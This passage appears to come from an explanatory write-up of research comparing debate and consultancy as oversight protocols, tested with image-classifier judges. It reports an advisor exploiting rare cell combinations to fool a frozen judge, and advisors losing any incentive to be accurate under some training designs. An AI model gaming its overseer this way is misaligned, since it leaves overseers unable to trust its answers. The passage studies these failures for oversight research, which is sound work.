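The researchers first trained a judge on randomly chosen cells and froze it. They then varied the strength of the advisors' search. At full strength, an advisor always made the move that suited it best. At lower strengths, it chose at random among its better moves, and at zero strength it chose cells completely at random.

In consultancy, searching harder made the advisor's answers less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. The advisor had found rare combinations of cells that made the judge mistake the image for something else. Accuracy changed much less in debate. At full search strength, it ranged from 4.0 points below to 1.8 points above its level at zero strength, and it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than in consultancy.

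A much simpler method did almost as well as debate. At zero strength, the advisor picks the answer that the judge would favour on average over all possible sets of four cells. Even at its best setting, debate beat this method by at most 2.9 points. The researchers conclude that the critic mainly stopped the advisor from reaching the combinations that fooled the judge, and added little else.

Averaging works for these images because a random part of a digit usually helps identify it. It would work less well for a long book, where a few random lines seldom answer a question, so the comparison may be unusually unfavorable to debate.

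#### With a trained judge

Next, the researchers updated the judge after every round, using the correct answer. The advisors always played against the latest version, so any combination of cells that fooled it became a training example. The judge could also see the answers that the advisor and, in some versions, the critic had named. The table shows how often the advisor's answer was correct in debates where the advisor chose two cells and then the critic chose two. The clothing images were altered to remove simple differences between the classes:

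| Protocol | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, critic only attacks | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Debate, critic names its own answer at the start | 94.0% | 76.2% |
| Debate, critic names its own answer at the end | 94.1% | 75.5% |

Debate no longer had a clear advantage over consultancy, and it did worse when the players took turns choosing single cells. The trained judge mostly accepted whatever the advisor claimed but penalised claims that the cells contradicted, which was enough to keep the advisor honest in most cases.

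Plausibly, debate beat consultancy with a frozen judge because it limited judge hacking, and retraining the judge limited it too. The experiment doesn't show that debate is useless with a good judge, because its advisors could only point to cells, whereas the theoretical argument for debate concerns a judge who can't do the reasoning alone. The researchers suspect that debate would help more when the judge lacks computing power than when it lacks evidence.

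#### What the judge learns to predict

In one of the two designs that failed, the judge couldn't see either answer, and the critic had to name its answer straight after the advisor. The critic often named the same answer as the advisor because any other would have lost. Neither side then had anything to gain from showing useful cells, and the judge's accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below its accuracy with random cells. Letting the critic wait until all the cells were visible avoided this, because the advisor still had to keep any other answer from looking better.

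In the other failed design, the judge learned only to say whether the advisor's claim was correct. In most runs, the advisor's accuracy fell to roughly 10%, the same as guessing, even as the judge got better at its task. One explanation is that once most claims are wrong, a judge can do well by rejecting everything, which leaves the advisor no incentive to be right. The researchers recommend training the judge to give a probability for each possible answer instead. This is easy with ten digits, but they don't know how to do it for open-ended questions.

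The larger obstacle is that the judge learned from correct answers. A developer who had correct answers to the questions that matter could use them to train the advisors directly. In practice, the judge would have to learn from questions with known answers and then judge questions without them, where it may make errors that its training never exposed. Human judges can also learn from practice, but nobody can retrain them after every debate.
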